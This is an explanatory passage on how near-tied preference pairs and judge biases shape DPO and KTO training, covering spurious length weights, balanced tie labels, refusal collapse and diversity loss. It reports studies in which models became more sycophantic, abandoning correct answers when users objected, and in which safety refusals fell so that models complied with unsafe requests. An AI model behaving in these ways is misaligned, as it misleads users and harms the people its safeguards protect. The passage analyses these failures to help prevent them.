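Suppose the judge from the previous section, whose scores have a random error of about half a point, also adds 0.3 points to the longer response in every pair. The table shows how often the better response and the longer response each win, assuming the longer response is better in half of the pairs.

| True difference in quality | Better response wins | Longer response wins |
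|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 66% |
| 0.1 | 55% | 66% |
| 0.5 | 74% | 63% |
| 1.0 | 90% | 56% |
| 2.0 | 99.6% | 50.4% |

The bonus for length almost never changes the winner when the responses are two points apart, so the labels contain almost no information about length. When the gap is only 0.1 points, they contain more information about length than about quality.

Random error alone doesn't have this effect. Without the bonus, the longer response would win half the time in every row, however large the error. With the bonus, the error reduces the bias, because it sometimes lets the shorter response win.

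### How DPO turns a correlation into a preference

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, work out how much weight DPO gives to a spurious feature. They describe each response by a list of numbers, $\phi(x,y)$. Some of these are causal features, which determine how good the response is, and the rest are spurious. The model is log-linear, which means that it has one adjustable weight per feature and gives each response a probability proportional to $e^{\theta \cdot \phi(x,y)}$. The implicit margin is then

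$$m = \beta\,\tilde{\theta} \cdot \Delta\phi$$

where $\Delta\phi$ is the chosen response's features minus the rejected response's, and $\tilde{\theta}$ is how far the weights have moved from those of the reference model.

The result depends on the average feature difference over the training pairs, $\mu = \mathbb{E}[\Delta\phi]$, and on the matrix of average products of these differences, $\Sigma = \mathbb{E}[\Delta\phi\,\Delta\phi^\top]$. The matrix measures how strongly the features vary and whether they vary together.

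At the start of training, every pair has a gradient weight of one half, so the first step moves the weights in the direction of $\mu$. If chosen responses are longer on average, the model starts to favor length immediately. As the margins grow, the gradient weight falls, and for small margins it is approximately $\tfrac12 - \tfrac{m}{4}$. With this approximation, the average gradient reaches zero when

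$$\Sigma\,\tilde{\theta}^\star = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mu$$

Suppose there is one causal feature, quality ($c$), and one spurious feature, length ($s$). Let $w = \beta\tilde{\theta}^\star$, so that $w_s$ is the amount that one extra unit of length adds to the implicit margin. Solving the two equations gives

$$w_s = \frac{2\,(\Sigma_{cc}\,\mu_s - \Sigma_{cs}\,\mu_c)}{\Sigma_{cc}\Sigma_{ss} - \Sigma_{cs}^2}$$

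Length can therefore gain weight in two ways. Moya and colleagues call the $\mu_s$ term mean spurious bias, which arises when chosen responses are longer on average. They call the $\Sigma_{cs}$ term correlation leakage, which arises when differences in length and quality are correlated.

The table works through four datasets. In each one, $\Sigma_{cc}$ and $\Sigma_{ss}$ are 1, and chosen responses are better by 0.2 on average.

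| Dataset | $\Sigma_{cs}$ | $\mu_s$ | Quality weight | Length weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length is unrelated to quality, but chosen responses are longer | 0 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Better responses tend to be longer, but chosen responses are not | 0.5 | 0 | 0.53 | −0.27 |
| Better responses tend to be longer, and chosen responses are longer to match | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0 |
| The same, but the judge also leans toward length | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.13 |

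In the second dataset, the model learns to penalize length because the chosen responses aren't longer than the rejected ones. We would expect them to be longer, since they are better.

Moya and colleagues prove that either mean spurious bias or correlation leakage "generically" leads to a nonzero weight on spurious features, meaning in every case except when the two terms cancel exactly. They cancel in the third dataset, which is less of a coincidence than it might seem. If a judge picks winners with Bradley–Terry probabilities that depend only on quality, and the model can represent quality accurately, then the weights that reproduce those probabilities minimize the DPO loss and give length no weight.

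A correlation between length and quality is therefore not enough to make length matter in the long run. But the cancellation fails if the judge favors longer responses, as in the fourth dataset. It can also fail if the model's measure of quality is noisy, because length then provides extra information about which response won.

Stopping training early can also leave a spurious weight. In the third dataset, the first training step gives length half as much weight as quality, and only later steps remove it. Moya and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a simulation where the labels depended only on causal features. The weight on spurious features rose too high, then drifted down, but was still above the predicted value after 15,000 steps.

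### Why more data doesn't help

A larger sample from the same source gives more accurate estimates of $\mu$ and $\Sigma$, but it doesn't change their true values. Moya and colleagues split the model's error after deployment into an estimation error, which shrinks as the dataset grows, and an error from the change in conditions, which does not.

A spurious weight does little harm as long as the feature keeps its relationship with quality. In the fourth dataset, the average implicit margin between chosen and rejected responses is 0.087, of which 0.067 comes from quality and 0.020 from length. If users bring prompts for which the better response is usually shorter by the same amount, length contributes −0.020 and the average margin falls to 0.047.

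These results assume that the features are fixed, that training changes only their weights, and that margins are small. The approximation to the logistic function is off by less than 0.02 for margins up to 1, and by less than 0.12 for margins up to 2. Moya and colleagues argue that near-ties naturally have small margins, but a small score gap doesn't guarantee a small implicit margin. A model that has learned to favor longer responses can have a large margin between two equally good ones, and DPO keeps increasing the margin on any pair that is always labeled the same way.

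### Balanced tie labels

Moya and colleagues propose tie training as a remedy. They take two equally good responses with different spurious features and pick the winner at random. They then add the pair to the dataset as an ordinary preference pair and leave the DPO loss unchanged. When each response wins half the time, the average loss on the pair is lowest at an implicit margin of zero, as the earlier calculation for mixed labels implies.

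Suppose the model has learned to favor length and has a margin of 1 toward the longer response. When the longer response is labeled as preferred, the gradient weight is 0.27 and training increases the margin. When it is labeled as rejected, the weight is 0.73 and training reduces the margin. The weights differ because the loss is convex, so a confident mistake raises it more than a confident success lowers it. Since the two labels are equally common, training reduces the margin on average until it reaches zero.

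If two responses differ only in length, the margin between them can't be zero unless length has no weight. The pair doesn't directly affect the weight on quality, because quality is the same in both responses. When responses differ in several spurious features, the weights on those features can offset each other and still give a zero margin for one pair, so a developer needs ties with many different combinations of features.

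The next table covers the fourth dataset with ties added until they make up 30% of the pairs. The two responses in each tie differ by one unit of length.

| Training data | Quality weight | Length weight |
|---|---|---|
| No ties | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| Ties with balanced labels | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Ties in which the longer response wins 66% of the time | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| Ties in which the longer response always wins | −0.01 | 0.81 |

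Balanced labels cut the weight on length by about a third and slightly raise the weight on quality. When the same ties are labeled by the judge from the start of this section, which picks the longer response 66% of the time, length counts for more than quality. If the longer response always wins, the model learns almost only length. The responses are the same in all three cases, so the harm comes from how the ties are labeled.

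Ties with larger contrasts shrink the spurious weight more. If the average squared difference in length were 5 instead of 1, balanced labels would cut the length weight to 0.03. With two features, balanced ties always shrink the spurious weight. To extend this result to the general case, Moya and colleagues have to assume that the ties don't strengthen the other causes of spurious weights.

The tied responses don't have to be exactly equal in quality, but they must differ much more in spurious features than in quality. In simulations with small random differences in quality, the weight on spurious features still fell sharply.

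### Tests on neural networks and hotel recommendations

Moya and colleagues tested the theory on a small neural network that saw the causal and spurious features only after a random nonlinear transformation had mixed them. They measured how often it picked the better option when the spurious correlations were reversed. Trained without ties, the network was right about 25% of the time, below the 50% it would get by guessing. Accuracy stayed at that level as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs.

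When ties made up a quarter of the data, accuracy rose to about 70% with enough training pairs, and the network did as well as before on data like its training set. With small training sets, the ties made little visible difference. The experiment is demanding because one of the spurious features had much less noise than the causal features (0.15 compared with 1.0) and predicted quality better than they did during training.

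In a second test, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta, chose between two hotels. Price, distance, star rating and amenities determined which hotel was better. Irrelevant details, such as the building's age, the size of the lobby and the street number, tracked quality almost perfectly in the 5,000 training pairs. Moya and colleagues compared training without ties to training on data with 30% ties. In the "informative" ties, one hotel had the best possible irrelevant details and the other had the worst. In the "uninformative" ties, the details tracked quality, which was nearly equal, so they differed little.

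| Training data | Correlation as in training | No correlation | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ties | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| Uninformative ties | 91.2% | 81.9% | 76.9% |
| Informative ties | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |

The informative ties helped more than the same number of uninformative ones, so the extra training data can't explain the whole gain. Even when only 10% of the ties were informative, accuracy with the correlation reversed was 81.7%, about halfway between the results with all uninformative and all informative ties. In a separate test that varied the number of ties, making them 10% of the data raised accuracy by 11 points, half the gain from making them 50%.

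With informative ties, the model did about 4 points better when the correlation between the irrelevant details and quality was reversed than when it was absent. This is puzzling, because a model that ignored those details should do equally well in both cases. The model may have started to treat an old building or a small lobby as a sign of a good hotel.

### Why not label the slightly better response?

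A developer who looks closely at two almost equally good responses might see which one is better. Labeling that response as chosen would seem to provide more information than a random label.

A judge's biases matter most in near-ties. In the first table above, a judge comparing responses 0.1 points apart picks the better one 55% of the time and the longer one 66% of the time. More careful judging would reduce the bias, but it takes more work and its benefit shrinks as the responses get closer in quality. The model then learns less and less about quality from a correct label, while still learning about length from any remaining bias.

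Even correct labels may leave spurious features unevenly split between chosen and rejected responses. If better responses tend to be slightly longer, the winners of close comparisons will also tend to be slightly longer, whereas random labels don't depend on length.

Developers could also look for pairs in which the better response is shorter, which have a stronger effect than ties. If the model has a margin of 1 toward the longer response, such a pair reduces it with a gradient weight of 0.73, compared with an average of 0.23 for a tie with balanced labels. But the developer has to know which feature to target, and training on these pairs has no natural stopping point, so the model may end up penalizing length. Balanced ties stop having an effect once the margin reaches zero, and they work on any spurious feature that differs between the responses, including ones nobody has thought of.

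Random labels remove the correlation by changing the data, which would solve the problem for any method. But they do so without anyone having to measure the correlation or identify the feature.

A more serious objection is that the judge deciding which responses are tied may be biased. A judge that adds 0.3 points for length will call two responses equal when the shorter one is actually 0.3 points better. Balanced labels then preserve this bias, because they train the model to prefer neither response and therefore to value the extra length as much as 0.3 points of quality.

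Balanced labels can correct only biases that the judge of the ties doesn't share. They are most useful when a developer can get careful judgments for a small set of ties but has to rely on quick judgments for the rest of the data. The model can then unlearn features that mislead the quick judge but not the careful one. The hotel experiment doesn't test this, because the researchers knew each hotel's true quality.

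### Choosing which ties to use

Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, ask which ties are worth adding when a developer can use only some of them. In the log-linear model, the gradient of the loss on a tie with balanced labels is

$$\frac{\beta}{2} \tanh\!\left(\frac{m}{2}\right) d$$

where $d$ is the difference in spurious features and $m$ is the implicit margin. The gradient is zero when the model is already indifferent between the two responses, so training on such a tie changes nothing.

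The most accurate way to rank ties is to estimate how much each one would reduce the model's reliance on spurious features, but this requires a gradient for every tie and an estimate of the curvature of the loss. Moya and colleagues also propose a method that takes much less computation. They train a model without ties, compute its implicit margin on each candidate tie and keep the ties with the largest margins in either direction. They prove that no other rule based only on the margins does better on average if the spurious differences follow a bell curve with the same pattern of variation as in the original data.

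They tested the rule on a new version of the hotel task and on a task with emojis. In the emoji task, each prompt had a safe response, which was always the chosen one, and an unsafe response. The researchers inserted blue diamond emojis into both, usually more into the safe one. To make a tie, they paired a safe response with a copy that had no emojis. Each task had 2,000 candidate ties and 5,000 ordinary pairs, and they again used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct.

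| Task and test | 500 random ties | 500 ties with the largest margins | All 2,000 ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels, correlation reversed | 74.6% | 92.1% | 95.3% |
| Hotels, no correlation | 85.7% | 92.9% | 95.8% |
| Emojis, correlation reversed | 59.3% | 68.4% | 75.5% |
| Emojis, no correlation | 77.5% | 81.3% | 84.0% |

On the hotel data, using a carefully chosen quarter of the ties gave most of the benefit of using them all. Accuracy was never higher with the correlation reversed than with no correlation, so there is no sign here that the model learned to prefer bad details, which it may have done in the earlier hotel experiment.

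Removing the emoji shortcut lowered accuracy on data like the training set, from 96.1% to 92.6% with all 2,000 ties. Some loss is natural, since the number of emojis did help predict the winner in that data.

When there were few ties, adding them after ordinary training worked better than training a new model with the ties included, but when there were many, it worked worse. With the 100 hotel ties that had the largest margins, accuracy with the correlation reversed was 67.3% for the model that continued from ordinary training and 55.9% for the new model. With all 2,000 ties, continuing gave 80.2% and starting fresh gave 95.3%. The emoji task showed the same pattern. The continued models also remained highly sensitive to the irrelevant details, however many ties they were trained on.

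Choosing the ties with the largest margins also helped with Qwen3-4B, a larger model, although Moya and colleagues ran that test only once. With 500 hotel ties and the correlation reversed, accuracy was 62.6% using the largest-margin ties and 27.2% using random ones.

In all of these experiments, the researchers planted the spurious features themselves, so they could build ties by changing only those features. With real preference data, a developer would need another way to make or find ties. Neither study tests balanced labels on real cases of excessive length or flattery.

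### Sycophancy without sycophantic examples

Sycophantic agreement is a model's tendency to give up a correct answer when the user objects. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measured it by challenging models' correct answers to 1,000 multiple-choice questions with messages such as "Are you sure?" The open model OLMo-3-7B switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% afterwards.

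Most of the increase came from pairs in which Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen response and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. Training on these pairs alone raised the rate to 35%, while swapping the labels lowered it to 0.6%. The larger Qwen model is 22.5 times as sycophantic as the smaller one by the same measure.

Yet the data contained no clear examples of the behavior. Blank and colleagues had a language model rate how strongly each response endorsed the user's view, and the chosen and rejected responses scored almost the same on average. When only one response in a pair endorsed a false premise, that response was chosen 10.6% of the time.

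The responses in these pairs are closely matched only in how much they agree with the user. They are not near-ties overall, because one model was far more capable than the other. The study shows that a model can pick up a trait that is invisible in individual pairs, but not that near-ties cause sycophancy. Dropping pairs with small score gaps would probably not have prevented the sycophancy, since the pairs that caused most of it differed greatly in quality.

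Blank and colleagues ranked training pairs by how closely their effect inside the model resembled the unwanted change in behavior. Removing the 60,000 highest-ranked pairs did not reduce sycophancy either. The trait seems to be spread across much of the data, and it took at least 75,000 pairs for sycophancy to reach the level of the original DPO model.

The contrast between chosen and rejected responses mattered. Supervised training on the chosen responses alone produced less than half of DPO's increase in sycophancy, while six other losses that use both responses raised it at least as much as DPO did. Across 15 pairs of models used to write the responses, the ratio of the two models' sycophancy rates explained about three-quarters of the variation in the trained model's rate.

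Blank and colleagues suggest taking the chosen and rejected responses from models that are about equally sycophantic. Sampling both from the same model is one way to do this, but it also tends to produce more near-ties, so the judge's biases matter more.

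## What does the model learn about acceptable behaviour?

Even if the judge has no biases, the labels don't show whether either response was good enough to give a user. A rejected response may be harmful, wrong or merely second best, and a chosen one may be the best of four poor answers.

### A comparison has no zero

Suppose the scores of A, B, C and D all fell by 3 points, to 5.6, 5.5, 5.4 and 0. A is now a mediocre answer, but the score gaps are unchanged, so each pairing rule makes the same pairs, the Bradley–Terry model gives the same probabilities, and DPO trains the policy in the same way. The loss depends only on differences between responses to the same prompt, so a change that affects them all equally cancels, as $Z(x)$ does in the derivation.

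The quality of the chosen responses still matters. Pan and colleagues derive a formula for the policy at the end point of DPO. If $\beta$ is 1 and the rejected responses are samples from the reference model, this policy reproduces the distribution of chosen responses. They conclude that one shouldn't expect DPO to produce answers much better than the chosen ones. If the chosen answers to some kind of question are all poor, the model learns to answer it poorly, and the developer couldn't tell from the labels.

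Comparisons also leave out how strongly people feel. In an example from *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025), 90% of users slightly prefer the first of two responses, giving it a reward of 1 and the second 0.5. The other 10% also give the second response 0.5, but they find the first offensive and give it −10. The first response has the lower average reward, at −0.1, but DPO favors it because it wins 56% of comparisons under the Bradley–Terry model, a rate that on its own makes the two responses look about equally good.

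A model's generated text can even become unusable during preference training while the model still ranks held-out pairs accurately. *ECHO* (2026) traces this collapse to a shift in the model's final hidden state that is common to chosen and rejected responses. The loss barely penalizes this shift. Across training runs, models with higher ranking accuracy tended to get lower scores from an external judge (correlation −0.78).

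### Labels with a threshold

An alternative is to label each response on its own. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, introduced a loss that needs only a prompt, one response and a label of "desirable" or "undesirable". They based it on the work of the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people value outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. The loss is

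$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\lambda_y - v(x,y)\big], \qquad v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\, \sigma\big(\beta(\log \rho_\theta(y) - z_0)\big) & \text{if desirable} \\ \lambda_U\, \sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - \log \rho_\theta(y))\big) & \text{if undesirable} \end{cases}$$

The ratio $\rho_\theta(y)$ is the same as in DPO. The reference point $z_0$ is the average of $\log \rho_\theta$ over the policy's own responses, which KTO estimates roughly from each batch. The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ are 1 by default, and $\lambda_y$ is whichever of them matches the label. If A and B are both labeled desirable, KTO raises the probability of both, which DPO cannot do when it trains on them as a pair.

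Whether B gets that label depends on how the developer assigns labels. In their main experiments, Ethayarajh and colleagues took ordinary preference pairs and relabeled every chosen response as desirable and every rejected one as undesirable, which they call "a naive assumption". With top-versus-rest labeling, the same method would make B, C and D all undesirable, even though B lost only narrowly to A.

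KTO did well even with these labels. Zephyr's SFT model scored 53.5% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, after KTO training on UltraFeedback, compared with 40.0% after DPO. It still scored 50.0% when KTO used only one response from each pair. These results support KTO's loss rather than absolute labels, because the labels contained no information beyond the pairs.

Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that part of the advantage comes from how KTO treats noisy labels. Its gradient weight peaks at 0.25 when a response is at the reference point and shrinks in both directions. When $\beta(\log \rho_\theta(y) - z_0)$ is −3 for a response labeled desirable, the weight is 0.045, whereas DPO gives a weight of 0.95 to a pair with an implicit margin of −3. KTO therefore gives almost no weight to examples whose labels the policy strongly contradicts, many of which may be mislabeled. But it may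 also give too little weight to correct labels that are hard to learn.

For responses that already have scores, Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest labeling those above a threshold as desirable and those below it as undesirable. With a threshold of 6, A, B and C are desirable and D is undesirable, which describes the four responses much better than any of the pairing rules does.

But near-ties cause the same problem at the threshold. If the developer sets it at 8.45, B is labeled desirable and C undesirable, although they differ by a tenth of a point. With the half-point judge error used earlier, a response whose true quality is 0.1 above the threshold gets the wrong label 42% of the time, compared with 2% for a response a full point above. A threshold therefore works well where few responses score close to it, but most rating scales have no obvious place to put one.

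Random errors near the threshold can partly cancel. If a share $p$ of similar responses is labeled desirable, and the two weights are equal, the net push from KTO is $2p - 1$ times as strong as it would be with consistent labels. For responses 0.1 above the threshold, it is 16% as strong. A response that is labeled only once still gets the full push. Ethayarajh and colleagues also suggest giving more weight to extreme scores, which would help here. If the weight were proportional to the distance from a threshold of 8.45, D would have 109 times the weight of C.

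Judges can misuse a middle category. *UXBench* (2026) tested how well language models predict whether users liked or disliked a chatbot's answer. Accuracy fell when the test included a neutral option, which many models chose for bad answers that were hard to recognize. Claude models called 38.5% of the disliked answers neutral. In a check on 30 pairs, rating each response separately from 1 to 4 still produced ties 60% of the time.

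### When both responses are refusals

An experiment by Razin and colleagues is the clearest example of preference training going wrong on tied pairs. They tried to make two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, better at refusing unsafe requests, which both models already refused most of the time.

Razin and colleagues sampled two responses to each unsafe prompt in the SORRY-Bench benchmark from the model they would train. A judge model classified each response as a refusal or a non-refusal, and refusals were always preferred over non-refusals. If both responses were the same type, they used the reward model PairRM to choose the preferred one. They then trained the model with DPO on 85% of the prompts and kept the rest for testing.

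More than 70% of the pairs contained two refusals. These pairs were exact ties by the only standard that mattered in this experiment, but one refusal in each was still labeled as rejected.

| Model | Refusal rate before DPO | Refusal rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% |

These rates are for the training prompts, and the drops on the test prompts were similar. After training, the models complied with some unsafe prompts that they had refused in both of their original responses. A tradeoff between safety and helpfulness can't explain this, because no part of the training rewarded helpfulness at the expense of refusal.

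The experiment measured only what the models wrote and how probable their responses were, so it does not show that they learned that refusing was unacceptable. The labels don't support that conclusion either. Refusals appeared as both chosen and rejected responses in the tied pairs, and when a refusal was paired with a non-refusal, the refusal was always chosen.

Razin and colleagues got similar results when they broke the ties at random, so PairRM's preferences among refusals were not the cause. A more accurate judge would probably not have helped, since the damage came from picking a winner at all. Random tie-breaking still gives each pair one fixed winner, so the push toward one response and away from the other doesn't cancel as it would if the pair appeared with both labels.

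Razin and colleagues attribute the drop in refusal rate to likelihood displacement, because the model represented the two refusals in each pair similarly and the chosen ones lost probability. Their theory predicts this loss better than it predicts which responses will gain probability. The refusal rate also fell when they trained only on pairs of two non-refusals, though it should have risen if the displaced probability simply went to the opposite kind of answer.

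When the training data was filtered to keep only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, DPO raised the refusal rate instead of lowering it. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs also worked, but beyond that the refusal rate fell again.

Such a small share makes sense because few pairs offered a choice between refusing and not refusing. Over 70% of pairs contained two refusals, so if the starting refusal rates also describe the sampled responses, fewer than 9% of Llama's pairs and fewer than 21% of Gemma's can have contained one refusal and one non-refusal. These mixed pairs tended to have the lowest CHES scores, so the filter removed most of the ties along with most of the similar responses. Its success therefore doesn't show whether removing ties or removing similar responses mattered more.

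DPO also worked on SORRY-Bench's own "gold" responses, which came from various models and that humans had labeled. The chosen responses became more likely, and the refusal rate did not drop.

Other experiments show that DPO doesn't always erode safety. *Safety Training Persists Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) trained models on safety and then used DPO to make them more helpful. The models kept 94% of their safety gains, or 90% with stronger training. But *where do llm values come from*, a study posted on the forum LessWrong, finds that the open model Olmo-3-7B-Instruct became safer during supervised fine-tuning and less safe during DPO. Neither study isolates near-ties, so they show only that DPO's effect on safety depends heavily on the data.

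### One verdict for several values

Two responses can also tie because each is better in a different way. Suppose one gets 5 for helpfulness and 3 for honesty, and another gets 3 and 5. Their averages are equal, but labeling either one as chosen favors one value over the other. Over many such pairs, a consistent rule for choosing the winner becomes a policy on how to trade helpfulness against honesty, even if no one intended it.

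*Helpful or Safe?*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, examines whether the binarized UltraFeedback dataset contains such a tradeoff. The original ratings did not cover safety, and the safety scorer described earlier disagreed with the labels slightly more often than it agreed. The study concludes that the labels are consistent with one particular balance between helpfulness and safety, and that readers should not treat them as a universal measure of quality.

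The evidence for this is suggestive but weak. An agreement rate of 45.2% on 500 pairs is only 24 pairs short of an even split, and a difference at least that large in either direction would arise by chance about 3% of the time. Many prompts in a general dataset raise no safety issue, so the safety scorer's order on those pairs may mean little. The scores are also used here only to compare responses, so when the rejected response scored higher, both may have been harmless or both may have been unsafe.

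The study examined labels and did not train a model on them. It is reasonable to infer from how DPO works that a model trained on UltraFeedback would pick up the same balance, but the agreement rates don't measure this.

### Does rejecting good answers narrow the range?

If DPO lowers the probability of every good answer except the best, the model could give less varied answers. Many studies have found that variety falls after preference training. Showing that near-tie labels are responsible is much harder, because maximizing reward also reduces variety.

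GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, explain why using the formula for the ideal policy that DPO and RLHF share. The relative probability of two responses under that policy is

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}\; e^{\,(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))/\beta}$$

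When $\beta$ is small, a small difference in reward becomes a large difference in probability. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) describes the same effect in terms of votes. If 80% of people prefer one of two responses that are equally likely under the reference model, the ideal policy with $\beta = 0.1$ gives the preferred response 99.9999% of the time. By the same formula, a 60–40 split becomes 98% to 2%.

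This happens even if every label is correct. We can see what near-tie labels add by comparing how much one response's probability grows relative to another's under accurate preferences and under a label that never changes.

| Pair and labels | $\beta = 0.1$ | $\beta = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|
| Exact tie, accurate preferences | No change | No change |
| Score gap of 0.1, accurate preferences | 2.7 times | 22,000 times |
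| Either pair, always the same winner | No limit | No limit |

In theory, the difference is clearest for exact ties, because reward maximization does not change their relative probabilities. When the score gap is 0.1 and $\beta$ is 0.01, reward maximization already removes almost all the variety, so B would be almost entirely lost even with a better label.

Slocum and colleagues propose a loss that controls variety separately from closeness to the reference model. It can keep an 80–20 preference close to 80–20, although they got the best results from a setting between that and ordinary DPO. They suggest that some amplification is useful because it filters out random errors in the labels. Their loss has no finite optimum for a pair that always has the same winner, so it can prevent accurate preferences from being amplified but doesn't solve the problem of ties being labeled with a winner.

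### Narrowing without near-tie labels

Reinforcement learning can narrow the range of answers a model gives, even when those answers are exactly tied. GRPO, a widely used method, samples a group of answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) compares this to drawing a ball from an urn and putting it back with another of the same color. A correct answer that happens to appear more often gets more reinforcement, which makes it appear more often still. Chance alone can start this process, even if all the correct answers are equally likely at first.

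*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows a similar collapse in very small models that pick each token using only the one before it. Every valid output earned the same reward. With $\beta$ at 0.02, 99.6% of outputs were valid, but their entropy fell to an average of 0.23. Entropy measures variety and is zero when the output never changes. All eight starting models showed the same pattern. No response in this experiment was rejected in favour of an equally good one.

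The training method also affects how varied the model's answers are. On GSM8K, *What pass@k Cannot Measure* (2026) found that GRPO reduced variety in all three runs, while training on the model's own successful answers, without penalizing any other answer, increased it.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) made the most detailed measurements of output diversity after DPO in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* They followed the open model Olmo 3 7B along three training paths and sampled 16 responses per prompt at each stage, on 15 tasks. They mainly measured how much the responses to a prompt differed in meaning. The "Think" path starts with reasoning examples from two teacher models, "Instruct" adds a broader mix of sources, and "RL-Zero" skips both SFT and DPO. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

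| Path | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Supervised training reduced diversity the most, although it involves no rejected responses. DPO reduced diversity much more on the Instruct path than on the Think path, probably because the Think model had little diversity left. RL-Zero shows that training on rewards doesn't have to reduce diversity much, but the RL-Zero models were also far less accurate, solving 50% to 61% of GSM8K problems compared with 93% for Think.

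Near-ties are unlikely to explain the 23 points lost to DPO, because most of the preference pairs match a response from a strong model with one from a much weaker model, like the pairs in the sycophancy study described earlier. So DPO can remove a lot of variety even when most pairs are probably clear-cut.

Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues repeated the measurement using only correct answers, to measure how much of the loss was real narrowing rather than the removal of mistakes. Real narrowing made up 83% of the loss on IFEval, which tests whether models follow precise instructions, but 57% to 64% on math and less than 10% on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. In creative writing, the final Think and Instruct models beat the base model in more than 97% of comparisons, but the number of effectively different stories among 16 samples fell from 6.9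 to about 2.6.

Results from other studies also depend on how variety is defined. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) found that diversity in OLMo-2-7B, an earlier model in the same family, fell at every stage from the base model through SFT and DPO to reinforcement learning. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) counted only outputs that were both valid and different in meaning, and found that preference training increased diversity compared with the base model. More of the valid outputs were duplicates than after SFT alone, but the increase in valid outputs outweighed this.

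None of these studies trains a model three ways on the same set of responses, with near-ties labeled as rejected, left out, or given balanced labels, and then compares how varied the answers are. That comparison would show how much the labels themselves narrow the model's answers.

### Using tied pairs to widen the range

An experiment in *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) comes closer than the others because it changes the pairs but not the DPO loss. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had to invent a person with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation. Any answer in the right format earned a reward of 1 and anything else earned 0, so all valid answers were tied. Before the experiment's training, the model named the person Astrid more than 10% of the time.

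Ordinary DPO used pairs of valid and invalid answers. The paper's method, DivPO, added pairs of two valid answers, with the rarer one chosen and the more common one rejected. The table shows results from 10,000 outputs, averaged over the three attributes. "Fresh" means the pairs came from new samples throughout training. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Training | Valid outputs | Distinct values per valid output | Distinct values in total |
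|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 24.1% | 1,100 |
| DPO, fixed pairs | 99.3% | 20.4% | 2,000 |
| DPO, fresh pairs | 99.99% | 8.5% | 850 |
| DivPO, fixed pairs | 98.7% | 45.0% | 4,400 |
| DivPO, fresh pairs | 99.8% | 54.1% | 5,400 |

Lanchantin and colleagues report the number of distinct values per valid output and conclude that ordinary DPO reduced diversity. That conclusion is doubtful for fixed pairs, because the trained model gave more than twice as many valid answers as the original model, and a larger sample tends to contain more repeats. It also produced more distinct values in total. With fresh pairs, DPO reduced diversity by either measure, even though every pair was clear-cut.

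The DivPO results show that labels on tied answers can strongly affect variety. Choosing the rarer answer produced about six times as many distinct values as ordinary DPO on fresh pairs, with no loss of quality as measured by the reward model ArmoRM.

The same idea worked where scores varied. When the model had to list five words for a story with a given title, ordinary DPO paired the best of 100 responses with the worst. DivPO instead chose the rarest response from those near the top of the score range and rejected the most common one from those near the bottom. With each group covering 30% of the range, the model's answers had 74.6% more unique words than after ordinary DPO, but their quality score was 6.4% lower. Because the top responses had similar scores, DivPO could choose an unusual one without labeling the others as rejected.

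Labeling one of two near-tied responses as rejected can therefore widen the model's range of answers if the judge prefers the rarer response. It should narrow the range if the judge tends to prefer the more typical response, but Lanchantin and colleagues did not test pairs labeled that way.

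## Does training on near-tied pairs help or hurt?

A developer who has scored A, B, C and D can train on the near-tie A–B, drop it, or use the two responses in some other way. In most experiments, a model learns less from pairs with very small score gaps than from the same number of pairs with wider gaps. A more practical question is whether near-ties do harm when a developer adds them to a dataset that already has plenty of clear-cut pairs, but there is less evidence on this.

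### Twenty-one ways to pair the same samples

*Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) makes the most systematic comparison. They drew 200 responses to each UltraFeedback prompt from the model they were about to train and scored them with the reward model ArmoRM. For each prompt, they picked seven responses: the highest- and lowest-scoring ones, the one closest to the mean score, and those closest to one and two standard deviations above and below the mean. They built a dataset for each of the 21 possible pairings, using the same pairing for every prompt, and ran DPO on each dataset with four starting models.

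Pairing the response two standard deviations above the mean with the one two below worked best in most cases. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this gave a length-corrected win rate of 48.2% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 45.2% for pairing the best and worst of five samples. When the lower response was instead one standard deviation above the mean, the win rate was 34.6%.

Xiao and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with 400 samples per prompt. The table shows win rates for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, where "SD" means standard deviation.

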